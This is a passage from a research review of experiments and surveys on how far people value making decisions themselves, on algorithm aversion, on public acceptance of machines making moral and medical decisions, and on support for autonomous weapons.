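Some of this was overconfidence. At the end, participants guessed that they had chosen correctly 57% of the time on average, but the true figure was 50%. The researchers therefore subtracted what each participant expected to earn alone from the point at which that participant was indifferent between choosing and delegating. This reduced the control premium to £2.50 in gain trials and from £4.18 to £3.53 in loss trials. Participants delegated about as rarely in loss trials as in gain trials, even though leaving possible losses to someone else might have spared them regret.

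These premiums describe the point at which people would switch, so they are larger than the amounts people actually lost. Many of the advisers were not worth hiring, and participants accepted many of the good ones. Compared with perfect delegation, participants earned £0.71 less per gain trial and lost £0.68 more per loss trial. The researchers paid each participant the average result of ten randomly drawn trials, so keeping too many decisions cost the typical participant about 70 pence.

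Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that participants knowingly lost money to keep control. When asked how well they had delegated, participants gave estimates that were close to the truth on average, and those who had delegated better tended to give higher estimates. This evidence is rather thin. Participants made the better delegation choice in about three quarters of the trials, and a person could estimate that share correctly without realising that nearly all of her errors were refusals to delegate. The correlation between estimated and actual performance was also modest, and in gain trials it was not quite statistically significant.

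Another weakness is that the researchers measured participants' beliefs about their own accuracy but not about the advisers'. Someone who had studied 120 pairs of shapes without finding a rule might well doubt that an algorithm could pick the better one 90% of the time, and her doubt would appear in the results as a control premium. The experiment also had no human adviser, so by itself it cannot separate a wish to decide from a dislike of machines.

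In an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues summarise, the alternative was another person. Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Given their beliefs about both, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time and gave up 8% to 15% of those earnings. People therefore pay to keep control whether the alternative is another person or an algorithm, although the two experiments differ too much to compare the amounts.

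### People who pay not to choose

An average premium for keeping decisions can hide people who would rather give them up. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, looked for such people with a method that removes any practical reason to keep the decision. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries while the researchers varied the prize in one of them. The researchers used these choices to estimate the prize at which the participant would like both lotteries equally. They then asked whether the participant wanted to choose between these two equally liked lotteries or let another participant choose. Choosing sometimes cost money and sometimes brought a bonus. Someone who likes both lotteries equally gains nothing from getting one rather than the other, so any money she pays must be for the choice itself. The matching seems to have worked, because participants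 who went on to choose split almost evenly between the two lotteries.

The researchers studied 1,422 online participants in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 27.1% were willing to pay to have the other person choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted the other person to choose would pay an average of 9%. Across all participants, the average premium for choosing was 5%.

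Even this average of 67 points overstates how widespread the preference was, because a minority with a strong wish to choose raised it. The median participant would pay only 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's expected value and worth about a penny. When the experiment was repeated with students in a Swiss laboratory, where the points were worth more, the average was still positive but the median was zero. In the earlier experiment by Bartling and colleagues, a much larger majority valued the decision, but the principal's choice also affected another player and the game was more complicated. Freundt and colleagues also found that the amount people would pay was unrelated to their answers on established psychological questionnaires about control and autonomy, so how strongly people say they value being in charge may not predict what they would give up for it.

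People also give up control more readily when deciding takes thought. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave online participants 16 investment problems, each with several options of differing risk. For each problem, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice count, or pay nothing and accept the choice of a stranger called Pat. They did not see Pat's choice, but knew that Pat usually chose the same as most people.

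The researchers varied how much work it took to keep control. Some participants had already solved all the problems, and their earlier answers counted automatically if they kept control. They let Pat decide 31% of the time. Others saw the problems for the first time and had to work out an answer to keep control. They let Pat decide 55% of the time. A third group had solved the problems before but had to select an option again to keep control. They let Pat decide 46% of the time, and reminding them of their earlier answers made little difference. Even the small task of selecting an option again apparently put some people off.

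The effect appeared again in further experiments. When a random draw replaced Pat, fewer participants gave up control, but the share who did still rose from 21% to 36% when they had to make a new choice. When participants knew exactly what Pat had chosen, the share rose from 60% to 68%. Saving time does not seem to be the main reason, since participants who had to choose again took about as long to finish the study as those who did not. However, the choices of those who kept control do not measure the intrinsic value of control, because they may have paid the 25 cents to get the level of risk they wanted.

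The findings of Dykstra and colleagues also affect how we should read the control premiums, because keeping the decision required almost no extra thought in the experiments that measured them. Guessing between two shapes is quick, the participants in Freundt and colleagues' study had already compared very similar lotteries ten times, and the principals in Zurich had to choose an effort level whether or not they delegated. In contrast, a person choosing a pension or a medical insurance plan can avoid hours of reading by delegating. We expect the premium to be smaller for such choices, and many people might pay to delegate them.

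A person can also hand over the work and keep the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before about delegating multistep tasks to AI agents in 45 everyday and work situations. In written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do a substantial part of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept final authority. Those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation, and those who expected to save money wanted more. These are opinions about imagined situations, in which participants did not have to pay to keep control and had no human assistant for comparison. They suggest that someone tired of making decisions may still want to be able to overrule whoever makes them.

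### Keeping decisions from people and from machines

If people pay to keep a decision because they dislike machines deciding, they should pay more when the alternative is a machine than when it is a person. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the two-part experiment with students in France and Japan, and for some students they replaced the human agent with a bot, a simple computer program. They wanted to separate three motives. Independence is the wish not to be affected by another person's decision. Power is the wish to affect another person's payoff or decide on that person's behalf. Self-reliance is the wish to carry out one's own decision, whether or not anyone else is involved.

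Some principals faced a human agent, so all three motives could affect their choice. Others faced a bot that decided for a passive human, who received the agent's payoff. These principals could still exercise power over a person, but no person could decide for them. The rest faced only a bot, which left self-reliance as the only possible motive. The principals knew that the bot picked its effort at random, but they still set the minimum effort at which they would delegate, so they did not have to accept a bot that performed badly.

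The table gives the intrinsic value of the decision in points, worked out from the differences that Ferreira and colleagues report.

| Who would decide instead | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, power, independence | 41 | 19 |
| A bot, on behalf of a passive person | Self-reliance, power | 42 | 31 |
| A bot, with no other person involved | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

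The difference between the first two rows measures independence, and the difference between the last two measures power. In France, independence was about −1 point and power about 6, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In Japan, both were negative, about −12 and −9, but the evidence is weak. Only self-reliance was positive and statistically significant, at 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Additional tests suggested that principals were not just avoiding the bot's randomness. People were therefore willing to pay to carry out their own decisions even when there was no other person to have power over or be independent of.

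Students in Japan valued keeping the decision about twice as highly when it would otherwise go to a bot alone as when it would go to a person. This gap could reflect a preference for human deciders, but a principal who faces only a bot also has no other person's payoff to consider. The first two rows give a cleaner test, since another person receives a payoff in both and only the decider differs. In Japan, the premium in that test was 12 points higher when the alternative decider was a bot, which could plausibly be chance. In France, it was practically the same for both deciders.

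Freundt and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. On average, participants were willing to pay half as much to choose a lottery themselves when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, although the amount stayed above zero. A desire for power can't explain this, because their choices did not affect the other person's pay. People seem to have wanted independence from others as well as self-reliance. Neri and Rommeswinkel also found a desire for independence in an earlier experiment, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with their own result. The evidence for self-reliance is stronger, since people also paid to keep decisions from bots and coins. However, a coin or a program that picks numbers at random is a poor substitute for an AI that decides well.

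In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) compared people's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent, both of which performed better than the participants. They ran two laboratory experiments in which participants' choices affected their pay. One was about hiring, which they treat as a social decision, and the other about forecasting, which they treat as an analytical one. The experiments also differed in the nature and number of the decisions. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to each agent. They delegated too little to both, even after the researchers told them that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

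Participants were reluctant to delegate to either agent, and somewhat more reluctant to delegate to the human than to the AI. If the experiments had offered only the AI, participants would have appeared averse to algorithms. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for decision autonomy. The comparison is good evidence against a preference for human deciders in these tasks. It is weaker evidence that people value autonomy for its own sake, because participants may have heard that the agents did better and still trusted their own judgment more. Such overconfidence would also make them underuse both agents.

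Schaap and colleagues tested how people weigh control against results in three experiments that compared an algorithm with a human expert. They report 841 participants in total, although the samples they describe add up to 631. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing part of their income. The expert and the algorithm each offered a return of either 3% or 21%, and each either invested the money automatically or left the final decision to the participant. In the second, participants had £1 of real money to invest. In the third, they imagined using a dating service that found matches with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

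| | Effect of better results from the algorithm | Effect of having the final say over the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.6 to 5.0 | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Investment of £1 | 3.1 to 5.1 | No clear effect |
| Imagined dating service | 2.9 to 4.2 | 2.7 to 4.4 |

When people invested, returns mattered far more to them than control, and control made no measurable difference when the money was real. In dating, control mattered slightly more than accuracy. The researchers suggest that people weigh control against performance differently in different areas of life. This seems likely, but the experiments do not measure the size of the difference. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, whereas an accuracy of 95% is only about a quarter higher than one of 75%. Participants might have cared more about control over their investments if the returns had been closer. The real investment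 was also only £1, and having the final say over it meant little more than choosing between two buttons.

The dating experiment is more informative about whether people want to keep control from machines in particular. Having the final say made the algorithm and the human expert more attractive by the same amount, 1.7 points. Participants leaned slightly towards the human overall, with an average rating of 3.5, where 4 is neutral. The investment experiments found no clear preference for either. People may therefore slightly prefer human deciders in personal matters, but their wish for control is just as strong with a human as with a machine.

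Experience also affects people's willingness to delegate. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the research centre RC Trust, describes experiments in which people repeatedly played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by letting a partner down. They were more likely to delegate to an algorithm again if it had earned them more money, and less likely if they had earned more by playing themselves, a pattern that a fixed attitude to machines does not easily explain.

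The experiments support the view that people value making decisions themselves. This preference appears in several countries and remains after researchers account for overconfidence or remove the practical benefits of choosing. It is usually modest, though, and a sizeable minority would rather not choose. There is little evidence that people specifically prefer humans to machines, since participants were often at least as reluctant to hand a decision to another person as to a machine. The main exceptions are the uncertain difference in Japan and the slight preference for a human matchmaker.

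Decision autonomy is therefore a weak argument for human authority whenever someone else would make the decision anyway. A woman who wants to choose her own investments has no more control if a human fund manager chooses them than if a program does. The same goes for courts and governments, so people who still want a human judge or minister must have some other reason. These experiments could easily miss that reason, because in most of them people decided about small sums of their own money, and nobody had to accept a machine's judgment of their character or let an algorithm divide a group's income.

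## Life-and-death decisions in the Bigman and Gray experiments

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, studied whom people want to make life-and-death decisions about strangers, a preference that a wish to decide for oneself cannot explain. The participants were recruited online from the United States and Canada. In most of the nine studies, each participant read about a single decider, either human or machine. Participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that the decider should be the one to make them, and that the decider should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the scoring of the last answer and combined all three into a permissibility score, on which 3 is neutral.

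In the first study, 242 participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them in a new car. The driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80. The difference is 1.6 standard deviations, more than seven times the average aversion in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. The program's score was only just below neutral, so the gap came mostly from strong support for the driver.

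In the second study, 241 people read about parole decisions. A committee scored 3.42, and a government supercomputer called CompNet scored 1.80. The two differed in more than being human or machine. The committee consisted of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, while participants learned only that CompNet made calculations, estimates and decisions for government agencies. Some participants may have wanted specialists or someone who could speak for the community. Participants also read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, and they may have doubted that a supercomputer could assess these.

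### Fixing the outcome

Distrust of the machine's performance could explain both results, so Bigman and Gray told later participants the decision and its outcome. In their main story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him. The operation cannot wait, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

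| Decision and outcome | Score for the machine | Score for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |

People still preferred the doctor when the surgery succeeded and Jason regained control of his body. The machine that saved him scored about the same as the doctor whose decision killed him, but the two scores are hard to compare because they come from separate studies with different wording. The text mentioned compassion only when Jason died, describing HealthComp as totally lacking it and Dr. Jones as having plenty.

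One study with 485 participants described a missile strike on a suspected terrorist and varied both whether a machine or a human officer made the decision and whether the strike succeeded. Participants rated both the machine and the officer higher when the strike succeeded, and the gap between them did not clearly change. Later, larger experiments on weapons also varied the machine's error rate.

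Learning how one decision turned out does not show people how well the machine usually decides. Participants rated whether the decider should make "these decisions", which covers future patients as well as Jason. Someone could be glad that HealthComp was right about Jason and still expect it to be wrong about the next child. The gap after a successful operation therefore does not establish a residual preference, because it could reflect performance distrust. Participants may also have been thinking of existing rules, which give a doctor, but not a computer, the authority to act in an emergency.

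### Whether a perceived lack of mind is the cause

Bigman and Gray propose that people object to machines partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Psychologists divide the perception of minds into agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. In the study where Jason recovered, participants rated the doctor's agency at 4.36 out of 5 and HealthComp's at 2.51. For experience, the ratings were 4.03 and 1.26. *'That's just weird'*, an interview study of experts on self-driving cars, found a similar concern. Some of the experts objected to the cars making decisions that could kill, and their reason was that the cars lack emotion, empathy or a moral compass.

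The researchers supported their proposal with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference another could account for. In the successful surgery, HealthComp's agency rating was 1.85 points below the doctor's. Among participants who read about the same decider and rated its experience equally, each extra point of agency went with about 0.355 extra points of permissibility. Perceived agency could therefore account for 1.85 × 0.355 ≈ 0.66 points of the 0.72-point permissibility gap. The same calculation gives 0.36 points for experience, although that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together the two estimates exceed the gap, so HealthComp has a small, statistically unclear advantage after adjusting for both ratings.

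This is weak evidence that perceived mind causes the aversion. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned the decider, but not how much mind each participant saw in it. People who already approve of a decider may therefore credit it with more mind. The missile study suggests that this happens, because participants saw more mind in the deciders when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although the descriptions of the deciders were the same. The agency questions also asked about thinking and planning, which are close to competence, so a low rating for HealthComp may simply reflect performance distrust, the expectation that it will make poor decisions.

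Bigman and Gray got better evidence from an experiment that varied the perceived mind. Its 485 participants read about a human officer, Colonel Jones. Support for letting him decide scored 3.27 when he was described as high in agency and 2.71 when he was described as low in it. For experience, the scores were 3.24 and 2.76. Descriptions of a person's mind therefore affect whether people think that person should decide. But participants may have expected an officer who plans badly to choose worse targets, and one who feels little to take less care over civilians.

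The researchers then tried to raise acceptance of a machine in the same way. They had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp. Half heard it speak in an expressionless voice and say it had no emotions. The rest heard it speak expressively and say it could feel emotions. The expressive version raised the rating of HealthComp's experience from 1.14 to 1.95, still near the bottom of the scale. Permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

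This failure also shows why mediation analysis can mislead. Participants who saw more mind in HealthComp were more willing to let it decide. If perceived mind had caused that willingness, the recording's effects on perceived agency and experience should have raised permissibility by about 0.56 points, four times the actual rise. A simpler explanation is that the correlation exaggerated the effect of perceived mind, though it is also possible, as Bigman and Gray suggest, that an emotional machine is unsettling and that this cancelled out the benefit.

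Newer experiments confirm that it is hard to change how much mind people see in an AI without changing their other attitudes. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient made people see more mind in it and give AI more moral consideration, but had inconsistent effects on how threatening AI seemed. Describing it as autonomous increased perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. An AI that seems to have a mind could therefore be more acceptable as a decision-maker because of that mind, but less acceptable because it also seems more threatening.

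### A doctor who takes the machine's advice

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people whether HealthComp, Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones with HealthComp's advice should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice, so 96 wanted a doctor to make the final decision.

This result is weaker support for human authority than it first appears, because participants did not know how often each option succeeded, and people who care only about results might well expect an advised doctor to do best. The 32 participants who turned down the machine's advice are harder to explain this way. They may have thought that its advice would mislead the doctor, or that a machine had no place in the decision.

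Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, found less interest in human oversight. In three surveys of about 100 people each, participants said whether computers or humans should make 18 kinds of decision, from choosing advertisements to sentencing criminals. The researchers told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that they could not, but this had no clear effect on preferences in any survey. The samples were small enough to miss a modest effect. An override also differs from the arrangement with Dr. Jones, because it lets a human step in after a computer has decided, whereas Dr. Jones makes the decision himself. People may value having a person decide more than having a person available to intervene.

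People may also want somebody to hold responsible. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents agreed that the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews studies of car crashes, which find that people tend to blame the human more than the machine when both fail to prevent a collision. Patients and relatives can therefore still blame a doctor who takes advice from a machine. In Australian discussion groups described in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, even the participants who most supported AI were uncomfortable with it replacing a health worker's decisions.

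### The same surgery in joint and separate evaluation

In their last study, Bigman and Gray told participants for the first time how often the deciders succeeded. They reused Jason's story and tested it in both joint and separate evaluation.

In the joint version, 201 people chose whether HealthComp or Dr. Jones should decide. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. The share was 72% when HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. The other 28% still preferred the doctor.

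In the separate version, 482 people each read about one decider and rated its permissibility. They all read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that their own decider succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. Overall, the doctor scored 2.94 and HealthComp 2.49, and the success rate made no clear difference to either. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

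The same advantage therefore persuaded most people in one version and had no clear effect in the other. One interpretation is that comparing success rates reveals what people care about, because they want Jason to recover but cannot make much use of one rate on its own. The opposite interpretation is that it hides a moral objection, because people pick the larger percentage while still believing that a machine should not decide.

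The doctor's scores help to test these interpretations. If participants in the separate version ignored HealthComp's success rate because they objected to machines on principle, they should still have rated an excellent doctor above an average one, but they did not. They apparently made little use of anyone's success rate, so their indifference to the machine's record is poor evidence of a moral objection. The questions were about who may decide, and people may think any qualified doctor is allowed to, whether or not he is better than his colleagues. But the scores for the missile strike rose when it succeeded, so judgments of permissibility depend partly on results when those results are vivid enough.

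The finding that the machine's success rate made no difference is also less certain than it sounds. If the groups were similar in size, the published averages imply that HealthComp's score rose from about 2.35 to 2.63 as its success rate rose from 75% to 95%. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase of that size.

The equal-performance condition gives some evidence that side-by-side comparison does not suppress the preference for humans. Participants in that condition also saw two percentages next to each other, and 93% chose the doctor. Most people gave up the doctor only when the machine had a higher success rate. The test is imperfect, however, because participants had no reason to choose the machine when the percentages were identical.

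A better argument that comparison hides objections is that the two versions differed in the question as well as the number of deciders. The joint version asked for a choice, and the separate version asked for a rating. Someone could think that neither the doctor nor the machine should decide without Jason's parents, and still choose the one more likely to help him. Even the doctor scored slightly below neutral in the separate version. The joint version also left out the doctor advised by HealthComp, which was the most popular option when Bigman and Gray offered it. Some of the 72% might have chosen that instead.

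Bigman and Gray later made a similar criticism of the Moral Machine, a large online study that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Its results suggested that people want cars to spare the young over the old and women over men. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they argued that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the way the study forced people to choose. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the Moral Machine team answered with data from sliders on which people could adjust their preferences, and these still favoured unequal treatment. But the sliders started at positions based on each person's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to leave them there. The dispute is a good reason to repeat the surgery study with more options, though it doesn't show that the 72% is wrong.

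The most informative version would show participants both deciders, ask how permissible it is for each to decide, and include the advised doctor with his own success rate. Without that version, the joint result is good evidence that most people would choose the machine over the doctor when it does so much better, but much weaker evidence that they think the machine has a right to decide.

We also cannot tell how large the machine's advantage has to be. Bigman and Gray tested only a tie and a lead of 20 percentage points. In a 2021 German survey described by Bonnefon and colleagues, people thought human experts were wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting whether someone would default on a loan or reoffend, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. HealthComp's 5% failure rate would meet that standard, but a 20% failure rate would not, even though it would still be lower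 than the doctor's.

Some people who kept the doctor may have doubted the 95% figure, but the study did not ask whether participants believed it. Others may have thought that no success rate would be high enough. Researchers call this attitude consequence insensitivity and have measured it more directly for whole occupations. Women in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* gave both kinds of reason for rejecting AI working alone. Some said it might be acceptable in 10 or 20 years, and others said it never would be.

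Kramer and colleagues found a similar shift towards computers in a different medical decision. They asked 177 people who should run a kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are not a good match swap donors. Participants answered before and after reading an article on the subject. Depending on the version, the article added that computers were already doing this job in some exchanges, that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates than humans, both, or neither. On average, preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. But people whose article contained neither statement also moved, so the shift was not just a response to information about performance. Reading about computers in this role, or answering the same question twice, may have been enough to cause it.

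In a further experiment, 154 people imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinated kidney exchanges. When the text did not mention success, participants moved 0.78 points towards computers. When it added that there was not yet enough data to compare success rates, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. People seem to have taken the existing use of computers as a sign that computers work well, and to have become suspicious when they learned that the evidence was lacking. We would expect this if people mainly care about performance.

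### How people expect algorithms to make moral decisions

Kramer and colleagues conclude that these preferences depend on people's experience with computers rather than their values, because no questionnaire about personality or values consistently predicted the answers. But their surveys were small and averaged over many kinds of decision. Bigman and Gray could not resolve the question either, because they included no decisions without moral content for comparison.

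Dietvorst and Bartels did make that comparison in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022). In two experiments, about 600 people considered six decisions about which of two groups should receive something, from shop coupons to a place on a rescue helicopter during a flood. The researchers told them that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (only the human) to 7 (only the algorithm). In the first experiment, the average was about 4.4 for the decision participants connected least with their moral convictions and 3.1 for the one they connected most. In the second, moral conviction still predicted a preference for the human after the researchers accounted for how important participants thought each decision was.

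Participants in these experiments judged the human and the algorithm together, so comparing the two directly does not remove moral objections to the algorithm when they perform equally well. The objections were moderate. An average of 3.1 shows a leaning towards the human, which is far from a refusal to consider the algorithm. Deciding whom to rescue first has no agreed right answer, so it is unclear what participants took "equally accurate" to mean.

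Dietvorst and Bartels think people object to how they expect algorithms to make decisions. In another experiment, 707 people judged an algorithm more likely than a human employee to maximise a measurable outcome regardless of anything else. This way of deciding resembles consequentialism, the theory that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Many people disagree with that theory and think, for example, that lying or harming someone can be wrong even when the results would be better.

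To test this explanation, the researchers asked about 1,600 people to imagine that their health insurer was changing how it decided which medicines to cover. Either a new employee or an algorithm would make the decisions. Some participants also read that the insurer would train the employee or algorithm to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. All participants rated how likely they would be to leave the insurer, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch).

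| New decider | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximise made people considerably more likely to leave. The same training for the algorithm made less difference, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to work that way. The gap between the human and the algorithm fell from 0.81 points to 0.42, so about half of the original objection seems to be to how the decision is made, which people would also object to in a human. The rest could be a preference for a human decider, or a belief that even a trained employee would make exceptions in hard cases.

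These results make it less clear what it means for a machine to decide better. HealthComp's 95% success rate measures good outcomes, and someone who also cares how a decision is made could accept that figure and still think HealthComp decides worse. This objection is closer to performance distrust than to a human-decider preference, because it holds that the machine's decisions are bad by a broader standard. But a higher success rate would not answer it. Researchers would have to tell participants how the machine treats considerations such as consent and fairness, as well as how many patients recover.

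People bring the same expectation to moral advice from AI. In four experiments with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expected AI advisers to favour whatever produces the most overall well-being, and that they distrusted advisers who reason this way.

The same two psychologists have also found that people infer morality from intelligence, which might weaken moral objections as AI improves. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine experiments with 3,895 people. In one, participants rated an invented AI called OmegaAI when it had very low intelligence, and again after a breakthrough had made it extremely intelligent. The researchers defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, but participants still thought the more intelligent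 AI would care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair (d = 1.07). They drew the same conclusion, less strongly, about a man whose intelligence rose after he took a pill (d = 0.56). Trust in the AI also rose sharply, while trust in the man hardly changed.

Myers and Everett consider this inference risky, because an AI can become better at achieving its goals without acquiring better goals. Their finding also suggests another reason why 72% chose HealthComp. Learning that it succeeded 95% of the time may have made it seem more caring as well as more effective. In that case, the comparison partly removed people's moral objection, rather than hiding it or revealing that they care only about results. Their belief that the machine was moral would still be based on its success rate, and they might abandon that belief if they learned that it had treated a patient badly.

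It is unclear how well the 2018 results describe attitudes to current AI. Bigman and Gray's participants rated imaginary supercomputers before chatbots came into wide use, and one of the agency questions was whether the decider could communicate with others. Today's AI models hold fluent conversations, so people may now see more agency in them. If low perceived agency causes the aversion, the gap between doctor and machine should have narrowed since 2018. Pauketat and colleagues measured how people regard AI, and Myers and Everett measured trust and perceived danger, so the newer experiments do not test this. Repeating the surgery study with a current AI model in place of HealthComp would test it directly.

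## Support for autonomous weapons when the machine makes fewer mistakes

Bigman and Gray told participants whether one missile strike had succeeded, but not how often the machine would hit the wrong people. Later experiments on autonomous weapons included that information. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Researchers usually compare it with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot chooses the targets. Neither weapon puts the attacker's own soldiers at much risk, so the main difference is whether a person or a machine decides whom to kill.

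In polls, opponents of autonomous weapons usually outnumber supporters. *How Do Americans Feel about Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (Carpenter, 2013) found that about 55% of US adults opposed them. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, although such weapons might keep them out of danger. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reported average opposition of 61% and support of 21% among 20,505 adults in 28 countries. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, most people in the same poll opposed the weapons even in countries that were developing them, including Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and China (53%).

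In newer American polls, support for autonomous weapons varies with the question. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults in which 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the same poll, 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% must have agreed with both statements, so most people who wanted a human to decide also doubted AI's reliability.

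### A bare question or a scenario

These polls are used in legal as well as political arguments. The Martens clause, a passage in the treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the treaties contain no specific rule. Campaigners for a ban cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons violate that conscience. Carpenter ran the 2013 survey to test this claim, and simply asked people how they felt about the weapons and why.

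The political scientist Michael Horowitz later repeated a version of that question and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. Other participants read scenarios first. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, their support reached 61% when the weapons protected US troops and worked better than the alternatives. Their support was 41% when the military used the weapons offensively and they worked no better. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violate the public conscience.

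Carpenter disputed this on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that the scenarios led people towards approval because they described possible benefits but no malfunctions or dead civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, which may differ from what they would accept for an advantage. Some people say they would allow torture if it were certain to stop a bomb, but they may still think torture is wrong.

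Horowitz replied that most people have thought little about autonomous weapons, so their first reactions may not last once politicians and campaigners start to argue about them. A question asked without context also mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist would oppose both an autonomous drone and a piloted one. Some of the participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Low support even in the favourable scenarios would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition.

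When a survey question doesn't say how well the machine would choose its targets, people have to guess, and Carpenter's respondents seem to have guessed that it would be no safer for civilians. According to Good Authority, their written reasons showed almost no sense that autonomous weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. But Carpenter's criticism of the scenarios is also fair, because they appealed mainly to military advantage. A better test would offer a choice between a human-operated weapon and a machine that harms fewer civilians, which would give people a moral reason to choose the machine.

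### An autonomous drone that misidentifies fewer civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran such a test in June 2022 with 999 US adults recruited online. Their paper, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, separates two kinds of concern about these weapons. Contingent concerns, which include performance distrust, depend on the limits of current technology, such as a machine's inability to tell a farmer from a fighter. Non-contingent concerns, which include a human-decider preference, would remain however well the machine performed. One example is the belief that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill.

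Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander had to choose between two drones. A human pilot would choose the remote-controlled drone's target, and a computer program would choose the autonomous drone's target. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants then said which drone the commander should use. A human commander orders the strike in both cases, so the experiment concerns who chooses the targets, not who decides whether to use force.

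The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group read nothing about how often each drone misidentified civilians. The other four read figures described as data from previous operations. Two of these groups read that the risk was the same for both drones, and one of the two also read that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Of the remaining two groups, one read that the autonomous drone's risk was modestly lower than the remote-controlled drone's, and the other read that it was much lower. The table leaves out the accountability group.

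| What participants read about the autonomous drone's risk | Odds of choosing it, relative to the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Same as the remote-controlled drone's | 2.0 times | 13% |
| Modestly lower | 10.2 times | 61% |
| Much lower | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

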